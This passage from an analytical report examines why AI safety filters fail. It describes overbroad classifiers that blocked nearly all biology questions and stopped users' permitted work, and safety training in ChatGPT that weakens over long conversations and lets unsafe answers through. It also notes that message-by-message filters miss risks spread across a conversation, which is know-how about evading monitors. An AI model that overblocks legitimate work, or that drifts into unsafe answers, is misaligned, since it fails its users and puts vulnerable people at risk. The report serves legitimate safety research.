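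Another reason for the broad policy was that the classifier was imprecise. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The August update added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the rules and cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either good or bad purposes), but it gives no miss rate for either version. Some of the drop in diverted requests could therefore have come from missing more of the requests the classifier should catch.

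In the meantime, false blocks stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

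The right amount of caution also changes with the model. In September, Anthropic told users to expect fewer blocks, including roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per session for some users. But according to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Fable 5.1's filters had fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

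### Missed self-harm and sexualised images

Misses are often harder to diagnose than false blocks. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) in response to reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental health crises. The company acknowledged that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked. It said this usually happened because the classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

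This explains the immediate cause but not why the scores were too low. Labellers who missed many severe messages could have lowered the scores, and so could a shortage of severe examples. In either case, a lower threshold would help even though the original fault was in the labels. OpenAI published no error rates or label details that could help tell these explanations apart.

A third possibility is that the filter lacked enough context. In a later post, OpenAI describes risks that become clear only over time because the signs are subtle or spread across many messages. A classifier that judges each message without the earlier conversation can't detect these risks reliably, however many correct labels it learns from. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context, which evaluators rated 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

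OpenAI's August post also describes a separate problem in the chat model. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later, because its safety training can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% by October. That figure measures the chat model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the filter improved.

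Even less is publicly known about the cause of the best-known image incident of 2026. In January, the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its chatbot Grok to undress people in photos and make sexualised images of children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. X responded by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences.

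Ofcom (2026) published an update on the investigation in October, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) again described the images as non-consensual deepfakes of adults and minors. But reports of harmful images can't show whether a filter scored them too low, its policy permitted them, or there was no filter. Diagnosing the failure would require the filter's scores for those images and the rules in force at the time.

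### Comparing the causes

| Failure | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 filter flagged harmless phrases and did poorly on real traffic | Unrepresentative labels | Strong for real traffic, where new labels helped; moderate for the phrases |
| Stable Diffusion's checker disagreed with people on 41% of images | Possibly a narrower policy | Weak; the test didn't separate the possible causes |
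| Two commercial filters missed nearly all violations in finance and law | A policy that didn't cover them | Moderate; other filters caught most of the same violations |
| Anthropic's prototype refused 44% of traffic | Strict thresholds and too few kinds of safe example | Moderate; the developers changed several things at once |
| Text reached a user after a correct flag | A programming error | Strong; the classifier had flagged the text |
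| Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions | A deliberately broad policy | Strong; the developer announced its caution at launch |
| ChatGPT's filter passed content it should have blocked | Scores too low for the threshold, for unknown reasons | Moderate for the low scores, weak for anything deeper |

Labels played a part in at least two of these failures, but there is no evidence that the labels were wrong in either case. The problem was which examples the developers had labelled. DALL·E 2's gender skew may be another such case. The clearest case of wrong labels is the DALL·E 3 classifier that learned from its prompts' labels, and OpenAI corrected those labels during development.

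Published failures aren't a random sample, so wrong labels could be a common cause of failures in use even if few published failures are traced to them. Suppose wrong labels and bad thresholds each cause 50 failures. If developers identify and publish 2% of the failures from wrong labels and 20% of those from bad thresholds, the public record will contain one failure from wrong labels and ten from bad thresholds.

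Wrong labels are probably harder to identify than programming errors, because they can distort the test as well as the filter. A programming error leaves a record of a correct flag followed by text that shouldn't have been there. False blocks are also easier to discover than misses, because users notice when a filter stops their work, but someone who receives a harmful answer they asked for has little reason to report it.

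Companies also choose what to disclose. Most of the detailed accounts here come from developers who had already found a fix, and nearly all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. A fairer comparison would start with a random sample of confirmed failures from several companies. For each failure, investigators would need the original labels, the filter's score, the threshold and the written policy.
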